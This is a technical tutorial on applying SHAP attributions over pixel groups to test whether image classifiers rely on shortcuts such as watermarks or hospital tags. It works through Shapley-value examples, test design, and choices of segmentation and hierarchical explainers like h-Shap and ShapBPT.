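# Using SHAP on groups of pixels to check what an image classifier relies on

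## Shortcuts, Shapley values and what SHAP does with an image

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods for explaining single outputs of machine-learning models. A SHAP method divides one output among the parts of the input, which for an image classifier can be regions of the picture. Each part gets a signed number, its attribution, which is positive if the part raised the output and negative if it lowered it. People who build or audit classifiers use these numbers to check whether a classifier recognises, say, a horse from the horse itself or from something that often appears with horses in its training photographs.

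The classifier's output does little to answer that question. A classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns one score $z_c$ for each possible class $c$ ("horse", "car", "train"). Usually a last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, and the class with the highest value is the prediction. Neither the scores nor the probabilities show which part of the picture produced them, so a "horse" score of 7 could come from the legs and mane or from a photographer's watermark.

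### Why a good test score can hide a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the classifier is meant to learn. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Its toy example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images that followed this pattern. On images that did not, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing because it had learned to use position instead of shape.

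The usual test could not have caught this. Practitioners normally split one collection of images at random into a training set and a test set, so any regularity in the first also appears in the second. Geirhos and colleagues count at least three rules that solve the star-and-moon task: look at the shape, look at the location, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller). All three give the right answers on such a test set, so they have the same accuracy. Collecting more test images from the same source doesn't help, because the rules give different answers only on images where shape, size and location indicate different classes.

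Real datasets have the same problem. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well on X-ray scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and predicted pneumonia largely from that hospital's rate of the disease. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that VGG16, a widely used network, uses watermarks in Chinese characters when it predicts the class "carton". Many carton photographs also have a web domain or a date in the bottom right corner, but the network is unlikely to use those because standard preprocessing crops away the edges of the image first.

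The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which examined a classifier of an older design trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The classifier had excellent test accuracy on horses, but it relied heavily on a source tag, a line of text in the lower left corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. The tag had long gone unnoticed because hardly anyone looks through that many photographs. Cutting it out sharply weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

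The tag appears in only a fifth of the images, so it cannot explain the classifier's accuracy on all of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the horse images by which regions mattered to the classifier and found four strategies: detecting a horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles and other riding equipment. A classifier can therefore use the intended region in one photograph and a shortcut in another of the same class, which is a good reason to want explanations for single images.

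If the shortcut is already known, a classifier's reliance on it can be measured more directly. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, trained classifiers on data with a planted shortcut, then compared their accuracy on images with and without it. The difference shows how much the classifier relied on the shortcut. This test requires a second set of images without the shortcut, so somebody has to know what to leave out. An attribution can be computed for an ordinary photograph and can identify a region that nobody had thought to remove.

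### The game behind the numbers

The mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definitions. A game has a set of players $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number to every subset $S$ of players, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$.

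For an image, the players are pixel groups: sets of pixels that the method hides or shows together. A coalition $S$ is the set of groups left visible in one query to the classifier, while a fill such as flat grey or a blur covers the others. Write $f(x_S)$ for the classifier's score for the chosen class on that partly hidden image. The value function is then

$$v(S) = f(x_S) - f(x_\emptyset),$$

the score with only the groups in $S$ visible, minus the score with everything hidden. If group $i$ is not yet visible, revealing it changes the value by

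$$\Delta_i(S) = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S).$$

This is the marginal contribution of group $i$ to coalition $S$, and it depends on what else is on show. A watermark may add a lot to a blank picture and very little to one in which a horse is already visible. Shapley's rule settles on a single number by averaging. Reveal the groups one at a time, note how much the score changes when group $i$ appears, and take the mean over every possible order:

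$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of the $n!$ orders in which exactly the groups in $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the groups before $i$ and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it.

### A horse, some grass and a watermark

Take a photograph with three pixel groups: the horse (H), the grass (G) and a watermark (W). The class is "horse", and the numbers are raw scores, before any softmax. Three groups make eight coalitions, so eight queries to the classifier settle the whole game:

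| Visible groups | none | H | G | W | H, G | H, W | G, W | H, G, W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v(S)$ | 0 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

There are six orders for revealing the groups. In the order H, G, W, the horse raises the value from 0 to 2, the grass lowers it to 1, and the watermark raises it to 3, so the contributions are 2, −1 and 2. The other five rows work the same way.

| Order of revealing | Horse | Grass | Watermark |
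|---|---|---|---|
| H, G, W | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| H, W, G | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| G, H, W | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| G, W, H | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| W, H, G | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| W, G, H | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| **Average** | **1.5** | **−1** | **2.5** |

The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For the horse, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one group and 1/3 for the coalition of two:

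$$\phi_H = \tfrac{1}{3}(2-0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(1-(-1)) + \tfrac{1}{6}(4-3) + \tfrac{1}{3}(3-2) = 1.5.$$

The attributions sum to $1.5 - 1 + 2.5 = 3$, which is the value of the full image. The classifier is correct, but the watermark contributed more to its answer than the animal did. The grass lowered the value for "horse" wherever it appeared.

Two simpler methods do worse on the same eight numbers. Hiding one group at a time gives drops in the score of 1 for the horse, −1 for the grass and 2 for the watermark. These sum to 2, which leaves part of the score unassigned. Showing each group alone gives 2, −1 and 3, which sum to 4 and so assign too much. Both sums are off because the horse and the watermark partly duplicate each other. They add 2 and 3 alone, but 4 together instead of 5. The Shapley value splits the missing 1 equally between them, which reduces the horse from 2 to 1.5 and the watermark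 from 3 to 2.5.

### Four properties, and what they apply to

Four properties single out the Shapley value, and each has a plain meaning for regions of an image.

- **Efficiency:** the attributions of all regions sum to the score of the full image minus the score of the fully hidden one. If the photograph scores 7 and the blank picture scores 4, the regions share out 3, and the remaining 4 belongs to none of them.
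- **Symmetry:** two regions that change the score by the same amount, whatever else is visible, get the same attribution.
- **Additivity:** if an ensemble adds up the scores of two networks, each region's attribution for the ensemble is the sum of its attributions for the two networks.
- **Null player:** a region that never changes the score, in any coalition, gets zero.

The converse of the null-player property is false, because a region can affect the classifier's output and still have a Shapley value of zero. For example, suppose an image has two regions, one of which is the horse. If the other region adds 1 to the output when the horse is hidden and subtracts 1 when the horse is visible, its effects average to zero.

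Shapley proved that only his value has all four properties, and writers on SHAP often cite this as the reason to trust it. His proof applies to games. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that a machine-learning model is not a game until somebody defines $v(S)$, and that the properties hold for that game. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) find in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that different ways of defining the game give very different attributions, which they think makes the uniqueness result meaningless. They also find that some definitions credit features the model never uses.

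The definition of $v(S)$ matters for shortcuts. If $v(S)$ is the average score over realistic images that agree with the visible part, a watermark gets credit even from a classifier that ignores it, because a visible watermark makes a horse likely in the hidden part. Chen and colleagues give a real medical example, a mortality model that did not take body mass index as an input. Shapley values of this kind still gave the index high importance because it correlates with measurements the model did use. Filling the hidden part with flat grey instead gives the watermark exactly zero credit when the classifier ignores it, but the classifier then has to score images unlike any it trained on.

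### Methods that share the name

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the name SHAP. They were not the first to apply Shapley's rule to model predictions, and they discuss three earlier methods that did. What they added was a common frame. They showed that six existing explanation methods all approximate a model's output by a sum of one term per feature,

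$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i,$$

where $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and that only Shapley values give such a sum three properties they considered desirable. One of these, consistency, is handy for comparing classifiers. If a change to the model makes a region's contribution larger or leaves it the same in every coalition, the region's attribution cannot go down.

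They also proposed more than one way to approximate the values, so the name "SHAP" can refer to different methods. Computing the values exactly requires a query for every coalition. If each pixel in a 224 by 224 photograph is a player, there are 50,176 players and $2^{50176}$ coalitions. One alternative is to use fewer players. The other is to use the network's internals instead of hiding parts of the image.

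| Method | How it uses the classifier | What gets a value |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Scores images with sampled combinations of groups hidden | Each pixel group |
| Partition Explainer | Scores images with groups from a nested hierarchy hidden | Each pixel group |
| GradientSHAP | Takes gradients at blends of the image and reference images | Each pixel and colour channel |
| DeepSHAP | Passes contributions backwards through the layers | Each pixel and colour channel |

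Neither KernelSHAP nor the Partition Explainer needs access to the network's internals. KernelSHAP fits the attributions to the sampled scores by weighted linear regression. The Partition Explainer, according to the SHAP package's documentation, returns Owen values, a variant of the Shapley value that averages only over orders that keep each group in the hierarchy together. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) warns that the usefulness of Owen values depends critically on how the groups are drawn.

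GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP need access to the model's internals. The SHAP documentation describes GradientSHAP, also called expected gradients, as an extension of integrated gradients. GradientSHAP blends the image with a reference image and measures how steeply the score changes with each pixel value at points along the blend. It multiplies that slope by the pixel's difference from the reference, and averages the results over many references. DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that works back from the output to the pixels, layer by layer, dividing up the difference between the actual score and a reference score. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) notes that DeepSHAP is very fast because it takes a single backward pass per reference.

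The two approaches give different evidence about a watermark. The 2.5 in the example above is the average change in the classifier's score when the watermark appeared. A reader can check this by hiding the watermark and looking at the score again. GradientSHAP never gives the classifier a picture with only the watermark missing, because every picture it uses is a blend of the whole image with a whole reference.

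Adding up the Shapley values of the watermark's pixels does not fix this, even when those values are exact. Suppose a watermark consists of two pixels, and a classifier's score is 1 if both of them and the horse are present and 0 otherwise. With three separate players, each gets 1/3, so the watermark's pixels total 2/3. If the watermark is treated as one group, it gets 1/2, the same as the horse. Integrated gradients also gives 1/3 each if the score is the product of the three input values and the reference is all zeros. Both the 2/3 and the 1/2 are correct, but they are solutions to different games, and the watermark looks twice as important as the horse only when its pixels are separate players.

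KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP also have different kinds of error. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe KernelSHAP as random but essentially unbiased, so more queries bring it closer to the true Shapley values of its game. DeepSHAP is biased, and repeating the calculation doesn't remove the bias because it gives the same answer every time for a given set of references.

So a result for one method does not automatically apply to the other. If a benchmark finds that GradientSHAP misses planted watermarks, KernelSHAP on pixel groups may still find them, and a success for GradientSHAP is likewise only weak evidence that KernelSHAP works. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag in the PASCAL VOC horse images with layer-wise relevance propagation, a relative of DeepLIFT, and cutting and pasting the tag confirmed that the classifier used it. This does not show that hiding groups of pixels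 would have led anyone to the shortcut. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) separates the two families in its comparison, listing the SHAP package's Gradient Explainer with the gradient-based methods and its Partition Explainer with the Shapley-based ones. Many papers just use the name "SHAP", so the reader has to check the methods section to see which explainer the researchers ran.

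## Stating the suspicion so that attributions can test it

People who suspect a shortcut often say "the model looks at the background", but this is hard to test. Some part of the background almost always gets a nonzero attribution, so almost any result fits this claim. A testable version has to specify the classifier, the class, the part of the background, the images, and whether that part should raise or lower the score.

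Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used heatmaps to explain networks that play video games. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. One of the 46 claims was that a network had mistaken a diver for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show that to be false. A more testable claim was that networks playing Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, learn to aim at gaps in the wall. The heatmap highlighted a gap, but when Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall, the highlighting didn't move with the gap.

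Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, show how to strengthen a vague hypothesis in steps. Their example is about single neurons, but the same steps work for the well-known suspicion that an image classifier predicts "wolf" from snow. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also mentions this suspicion.

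1. The classifier looks at the background. (Nothing could refute this.)
2. In some wolf photographs, the snow gets a positive attribution. (One photograph in ten thousand would be enough.)
3. In most held-out wolf photographs with snow, the snow gets a positive attribution for "wolf". (This can easily turn out false.)
4. The snow also gets more than equally large patches of grass do in other wolf photographs. If the classifier uses any open ground, the two will be about equal.

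The last version includes a rival explanation and a result that would favour it. The general shortcut hypothesis is that, for classifier $f$ and output $z$, the pixel group covering feature $A$ gets an attribution of at least $t$ in images of kind $D$, and a higher one than control group $B$. If the feature is expected to lower the score, its attribution should instead be at most $-t$ and lower than the control group's. Whoever runs the test should fix $t$, $D$ and $B$ before computing anything.

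$D$ should be a random sample of all held-out images that contain the feature, and only those. *ExSum* (2022) points out that people who say a model relies on a watermark usually mean on any image with the watermark, not on a few selected ones. Images without the feature should be excluded because the claim isn't about them. In the PASCAL VOC data, only about a fifth of the horse pictures had the source tag, so a claim about "most horse pictures" would have failed even though the shortcut was real.

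### Drawing the intended region

The analyst also has to fix the intended region before seeing the attributions, because its border can otherwise be adjusted to match them. An outline traced around the object is often too tight.

Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, ran KernelSHAP on classifiers of computer-generated German traffic signs. Exact masks marked which pixels belonged to each sign. For a network trained on 82 signs of various shapes, about 58% of the positive attribution in pictures of triangular signs fell on the sign itself. For a network of the same design trained only on triangular signs, the figure was 66%. The likely reason is that the first network could use a sign's outline, which is visible only against the background, to tell triangles from circles, while the outline didn't help the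 second network distinguish between triangular signs. The second network also had only 25 classes to tell apart, so shape may not explain the whole difference.

The mask for a traffic sign should therefore include a margin around the sign. Nobody can say exactly how wide the margin should be, so it makes sense to report the result with and without it.

Context further away is harder to judge. Sielemann and colleagues also placed signs in their most probable surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside and a children warning in town. One network trained on these pictures scored 99.89% on test images of the same kind, against 99.88% for a network trained with random surroundings. On test images with random surroundings, the first network did slightly worse, 99.80% against 99.83%. The differences are tiny, but the advantage on matching surroundings appeared in every comparison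 they made. A classifier's designers have to decide whether it may use the surroundings, based on where people will use it. Until they do, it is best to give such context a separate mask instead of counting it as a fault.

### Choosing the output

SHAP can divide up a class's raw score (its logit), its probability, or the difference between two logits, and the answers differ. With two classes, the probability depends only on how far the first logit is ahead of the second:

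$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}}.$$

| $z_1 - z_2$ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.998 |

If $z_2$ stays at 0, raising $z_1$ from 0 to 2 increases the probability by 0.381, but raising it from 4 to 6 increases the probability only from 0.982 to 0.998. This flattening is called saturation.

Suppose the lungs in a radiograph add 4 to the difference and a hospital tag adds 2, whatever else is visible, and the difference is 0 when everything is hidden. With the difference as the output, the attributions are 4 and 2, so the tag gets a third of the total. With the probability as the output, the tag adds 0.381 if it appears first and 0.016 if it appears second, which averages to 0.198. The lungs get 0.299, so the tag's share is now 40%, although the classifier is the same. Somebody who only hid the tag in the full image would see the probability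 drop by 0.016 and might dismiss the change.

A single logit can also mislead when the tag affects both classes equally. If the tag raises the logits for "pneumonia" and "healthy" by 2 each, its attribution for "pneumonia" is 2, even though it has no effect on the prediction. Its attribution for the difference between the logits is correctly zero. Computing attributions for the difference requires no extra queries, because by additivity they equal the attributions for "pneumonia" minus those for "healthy".

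For most shortcut hypotheses, the difference between two classes' logits is the best choice. With more than two classes, the hypothesis has to include the rival class, for example "wolf" against "dog". A classifier with a single yes-or-no output needs no subtraction, because its logit is already the log-odds of "yes".

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, had a similar problem with a different heatmap method. They trained a network to recognise which of three hospital systems a chest radiograph came from, and many parts of the image raised the probability of the right one. To see which parts mattered most, they subtracted the scores for the other two systems and then the image's average score.

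### What to compare with what

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, advise computing attributions for images that contain the suspected feature and for the class it goes with. They tested gradient-based methods, but the advice applies to pixel groups too, because SHAP can measure the effect of hiding a feature only in images that contain it.

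A high attribution for the tag in those images still has several possible explanations. Each of these comparisons removes one.

| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Images with the tag against the same corner in images without it | The corner, or the fill placed over it, changes the score whatever is there |
| Tagged images of ill patients against tagged images of healthy ones | The group covering the tag also shows signs of the disease, or the tag matters only next to such signs |
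| Correct predictions against wrong ones | The pattern exists only in images that the classifier gets right |
| The classifier against one trained without the correlation | The method highlights the tag for any classifier, perhaps because it is bright |

The first comparison may require new labels. A chest drain is a tube that treats a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, so it often appears in radiographs with that diagnosis. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) had to add its own non-expert labels to show which pneumothorax images in the public dataset CheXpert contained a drain. The images without a drain are important because a classifier that relies on drains may miss patients who haven't had treatment yet, as Zech and colleagues warn.

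The third comparison can mislead. Healthy patients whom the classifier wrongly flags have high scores by definition, so by the efficiency property their attributions tend to be higher across the image. It is safer to compare the tag's attribution with that of a control patch in the same image, then check whether the gap appears in both sets.

The second classifier takes the most work. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) gives a good example to follow. One network learned hair colour from 4,975 blond women, 4,975 non-blond men and only 25 people in each of the other two groups. A reference network learned the same task from 2,500 people per group, except that only 1,374 blond men were available. A third network learned to predict gender, to show where in the image that information was. Achara and colleagues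 wrote down a null and an alternative hypothesis for each comparison and did not assume that the reference network was free of shortcuts. Their attributions came from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, so only the design carries over to pixel-group SHAP.

A simple classifier trained to predict gender from each network's internal features did almost as well on the reference network as on the skewed one. Finding that a network encodes a feature is therefore not evidence that its decisions depend on that feature.

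### Shortcuts that no region can isolate

A pixel group can cover a tag, a watermark, a chest drain or a pen mark on a photograph of skin, because each occupies a region of the image. Snow also occupies a region, though a larger one. A pixel group cannot cover blur, overall brightness, scanner noise or compression separately from the object, because they affect the same pixels that show it.

Adebayo and colleagues, for example, planted a shortcut by blurring the background in images of one class. A mask can match that background exactly, but hiding the background removes both the trees and the blur. If the background gets a high attribution, the attribution doesn't show whether the classifier relied on the trees or the blur.

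A shortcut is harder to detect when it lies inside the intended region. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a hip-fracture classifier that used the patient's age and gender, the scanner model and the hospital department. On a test set rebalanced for these variables, it did no better than random guessing. If the scanner's characteristics are visible in the bone, every attribution could fall on the hip, and the classifier would appear to work as intended.

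Zech and colleagues found both kinds of shortcut in the same data. Metal tokens that mark the patient's left or right side strongly influenced the network that recognised hospitals. But when they divided each image into the 49 cells of the network's last convolutional layer, an average of 35.7 cells were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Each cell also draws on pixels outside its own square, so the figure probably overstates how much information each patch of the radiograph contains about the hospital. A similar network distinguished emergency-department radiographs from ward radiographs without error. The researchers later discovered that the emergency department's scans were stored with black and white reversed.

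Pixel groups are the wrong tool for testing a suspected feature of this kind. A balanced test set or an edit to the whole image, such as undoing a colour reversal, tests it more directly.

### A test plan for a hospital tag

The plan below uses the setting of Zech and colleagues. Hospital A is Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the radiographs were positive for pneumonia, and hospital B is the NIH Clinical Center, where 1.2% were. The plan's thresholds and sample sizes are illustrative.

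| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Classifier | A network trained to detect pneumonia on radiographs from A and B together |
| Suspected feature | The metal token in the corner of A's radiographs |
| Output | The logit for "pneumonia" from a single yes-or-no output |
| Intended region | The lungs and the edges of the heart and diaphragm, drawn by a radiologist |
| Images | 400 held-out radiographs from A, one per patient: 100 random ones for each combination of token or no token, pneumonia or no pneumonia |
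| Main prediction | The token's median attribution is at least +0.5 in the 200 images that have one |
| Control patches | An empty corner of the same image, and the token's usual place in images without one: both medians are less than half the token's |
| Both classes | The token's median is at least +0.5 in patients with and without pneumonia separately |
| Right and wrong predictions | The token exceeds the empty corner in both sets |
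| Second classifier | Same design and amount of data, but equal pneumonia rates at A and B: the token's median is less than half as large |
| Result against the hypothesis | The main prediction fails, or any comparison does |

The threshold of 0.5 is based on the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals. The log-odds of pneumonia are $\ln(0.342/0.658) = -0.65$ at A and $\ln(0.012/0.988) = -4.41$ at B, so a classifier that used only the hospital, and used it fully, would score A's patients about 3.8 higher than B's. The threshold is roughly an eighth of that difference, and an attribution of 0.5 multiplies the odds of pneumonia by about 1.6. If B's tokens look different from A's, they should have a negative attribution for the same reason, which is a useful extra test.

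Zech and colleagues trained several classifiers like the second one, so it is feasible. They measured AUC, the chance that a random image with pneumonia scores higher than a random image without it. With a pneumonia rate of 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from A and B and 0.732 on images from a third hospital system. With rates of 9.9% at A and 0.1% at B, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from A and B but fell to 0.641 on images from the third system. The network trained with unequal rates clearly used which hospital an image came from, but these figures don't show whether it recognised the hospital by the token.

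The plan could also miss a classifier that does rely on the hospital. Suppose that recognising hospital A adds 3 to the logit, and that any one of ten pixel groups is enough to recognise it. Whichever of the ten appears first adds the whole 3 and the others add nothing, so each gets an attribution of 0.3 on average. The token would then fail the threshold even though the classifier depends heavily on the hospital. A low attribution therefore counts against the token being the main cue, but testing the broader suspicion about the hospital requires a test set with equal pneumonia rates at A and B.

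## Choosing the pixel groups

The pixel groups are the players in the Shapley game, so changing the groups changes the game. The hospital token was one of ten groups that could each identify hospital A. Whichever of them appears first adds the whole 3 to the logit, so each got 0.3, below the threshold of 0.5. If the other nine are merged into one group, there are only two players and each gets 1.5, which puts the token well above the threshold. Both values are correct, and the classifier, the image and the fill are the same. A threshold is therefore meaningless unless the plan also lists the groups.

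Something similar happens with real classifiers. Rashid and colleagues explained the predictions of SwinViT, a vision transformer, on 621 photographs. In their example images, the Partition Explainer, which uses rectangles, gave a lot of attribution to the background. When the groups followed the colours in the photograph instead, most of the attribution fell on the object. Somebody checking for a background shortcut could reach opposite conclusions from the two maps. Rashid and colleagues consider the background attribution a fault of the rectangles. They may be right, but nobody knows which regions SwinViT used.

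### Cancellation and crossed borders

In a photograph of a land bird in front of a lake, one square cell might cover part of the wing and some water. Suppose the output is the landbird logit minus the waterbird logit, and that the wing adds 1.2 and the water subtracts 0.9, whatever else is visible. Because the two always appear together, the cell gets +0.3 and looks almost irrelevant, even though the water in it strongly affects the output. More queries don't help, because every coalition includes both the wing and the water or neither, but cutting the cell along the bird's outline lets SHAP score them separately.

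A cell that crosses the border of a region mask causes a different error. Software usually spreads a group's attribution evenly over its pixels, so if 60% of a cell lies inside the bird's mask, 60% of the cell's attribution is counted as the bird's. Suppose the cell's attribution is +2.0 and the background produced all of it. The bird still gets +1.2. If the rest of the bird has +1 and the rest of the background has +1, the object share (attribution inside the mask divided by total attribution) comes out as 2.2/4, or 55%, instead of the correct 25%.

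This affects small artefacts most. A token of 20 by 10 pixels fills about a fifth of a 32 by 32 cell. If the token alone gives the cell an attribution of +2.0, only 0.39 of that falls inside the token's mask, which is again below the threshold.

### Grids, superpixels, masks and segmentation models

A square grid is the simplest option. It needs no annotation, and the cells are the same in every image. A 224 by 224 photograph has 49 cells of 32 by 32 pixels, or 196 of 16 by 16. But many cells contain both object and background. The outline of a round object 100 pixels wide passes through about 12 of the larger cells, which together cover more area than the object does. Halving the side of the cells roughly halves the area of these mixed cells, but it quadruples the number of cells SHAP has to score.

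Superpixels are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), a standard algorithm for drawing them, takes little compute and needs no queries to the classifier. Superpixels follow visible edges better than squares do, but *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* points out that they can still break up one object or merge unrelated things of the same colour. They also differ from image to image, so the SHAP values for "superpixel 17" can't be meaningfully averaged over 200 radiographs.

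The choice of superpixel algorithm also affects the results. In *Towards Explainable Image Classification*, Hasić ran the same sampling estimate of Shapley values on superpixels from two algorithms, SLIC and Quickshift, and measured how well the attributions ranked the regions. The insertion score is the average class probability as regions are revealed from the highest attribution to the lowest, so higher is better. The deletion score is the average as regions are hidden in the same order, so lower is better. For ResNet-18, a small standard network, the insertion score was 61.6 out of 100 with Quickshift and 55.4 with SLIC. Quickshift did better on insertion for all four networks and on deletion for three. These scores are weak evidence about which algorithm would better expose a shortcut, because the regions being revealed and hidden also differ between the two algorithms.

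If the groups follow region masks, no group crosses a region's border. For the hospital tag, the groups could be the token, the lungs, an empty corner and everything else. Four groups make only 16 coalitions, so the SHAP values can be computed exactly. However, somebody has to draw the masks, and the grouping can only test the regions they drew. Contributions inside "everything else" can also cancel unnoticed. Filling an object exactly to its outline leaves its silhouette visible, which is another reason for a margin.

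A segmentation model can draw the masks automatically. The best-known is the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects in arbitrary photographs. Rashid and colleagues note that its masks overlap and leave gaps, so they aren't a valid set of Shapley players until each pixel belongs to exactly one group. One way to resolve the overlaps is to paint the masks from largest to smallest, letting later ones overwrite earlier ones. Hasić collects the uncovered pixels in a residual segment. If SAM misses a faint watermark, the watermark ends up in that segment with everything else left uncovered. Explain Any Concept, a method that computes Shapley values for SAM segments, can't correct this later because it never redraws the segments. It is also slow, taking about 60 seconds per image according to Hasić.

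### Trees of rectangles

A tree lets the explainer start with large groups and divide only some of them, which saves queries on regions that have little effect on the classifier's output. SHAP's Partition Explainer can build an axis-aligned tree by halving the image across its longer side, then repeating this on each piece, down to single pixels if the query budget allows.

The first cuts don't depend on what the image contains and often go through the object. Reaching a small region takes many more cuts, and the computation needed for a fully expanded tree grows about fourfold with each level. According to Rashid and colleagues, the explainer saves queries by next splitting the region with the largest total attribution. This makes cancellation worse. A region with +1.2 from a bird and −0.9 from water has a total of only 0.3, so the explainer may run out of queries before splitting it.

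The position of a feature in the tree also affects its Owen value. In the earlier example, ten groups can each identify the hospital. If the first cut separates the token from the other nine, the token gets 1.5. If it takes three cuts to isolate the token, it gets 0.375, because each level halves the chance that the token appears before all the others. Two images can therefore give different values for the same token only because it is in a different place.

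*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022) proposed h-Shap, which divides the image into four quadrants and computes their exact Shapley values with 16 queries to the classifier. It then repeats this within each quadrant whose value exceeds a threshold, until the cells reach a minimum size. If the image has $n$ cells of that size and $k$ of them are relevant, this takes at most $16\,k\log_4 n$ queries, so finding one relevant cell among 4,096 takes at most 96.

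Teneggi and colleagues tested h-Shap on three tasks where the target was known: crosses among other coloured shapes, infected cells in blood smears, and green traffic lights. On all three, it marked the targets more accurately than the SHAP package's explainers and ran about 10 to 100 times faster. These tasks suit the method because one target anywhere in the image is enough for a positive label. They prove that h-Shap recovers the exact Shapley values only under an assumption of this kind.

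For shortcuts, h-Shap has serious gaps:

- It discards quadrants with negative values, so it can't find a feature that lowers the score.
- Once it moves into a quadrant, it hides everything outside. A watermark that matters only next to a horse in another quadrant then has no effect and drops out.
- The final map gives every relevant cell the same weight, so it cannot show that the watermark mattered more than the horse.
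- It can miss a feature that falls across several quadrants, and it breaks down when the cells are too small for the classifier to recognise anything in them. In the blood smears this happened with patches of 5 by 5 pixels.

### Trees that follow the image

ShapBPT, the method of Rashid and colleagues, builds its tree from the bottom up. Every pixel starts as its own region. At each step, the algorithm merges the two adjacent regions with the smallest distance

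$$\text{dist}(T_i, T_j) = \text{clr}^2(T_i, T_j)\cdot \text{area}(T_i, T_j)\cdot \sqrt{\text{pr}(T_i, T_j)}.$$

All three terms describe the region that the merger would create. The colour term $\text{clr}^2$ is the squared difference between the highest and lowest values in each colour channel, summed over the channels. The other terms are the region's area and perimeter. A 224 by 224 photograph requires 50,175 mergers, none of which involves querying the classifier. Reversing the order of the mergers gives the tree, with the last merger as the first cut.

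Suppose that merging two patches of sky gives a region whose values span 10 units in each of three channels. The colour term is $3 \times 10^2 = 300$. If merging a patch of sky with part of a dark bird gives a region of the same size and perimeter but a range of 100 in each channel, the colour term is 30,000. The distance is 100 times as large, so the sky patches merge much earlier and the bird's outline remains further up the tree. The area term delays merges that form large regions, which keeps the tree balanced.

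Rashid and colleagues tested the formula on 100 photographs, with 100 queries for each. They measured how well the pixels with the highest attributions overlapped the object's mask at the best cut-off. Removing the colour term reduced this overlap by 24.4%, and removing the perimeter term reduced it by 3.8%. A tree that depends so much on colour will do poorly on a white bird on snow or a faint watermark.

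The main comparison between ShapBPT and axis-aligned trees used budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 queries per image. It covered seven experiments, including three ImageNet classifiers, an object detector, a classifier of facial attributes and a system for finding defects in hazelnuts. Across the experiments, ShapBPT did better on average on insertion, deletion and two measures of overlap with the object's mask. There were exceptions, such as ResNet-50, another standard classifier, for which the axis-aligned tree had a slightly better insertion score.

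The overlap measures assume that the classifier relies on the object, which is what a shortcut check is supposed to test. Rashid and colleagues avoided this problem in one experiment by replacing the network with a formula whose output was the fraction of the object's pixels left visible, so the right answer was known for all 574 images. ShapBPT beat the axis-aligned tree at every budget, and the axis-aligned tree needed far more queries to reach a similar result. This is good evidence that ShapBPT finds objects efficiently, but weaker evidence about how well it finds shortcuts, because the formula's output did not depend on anything outside the object.

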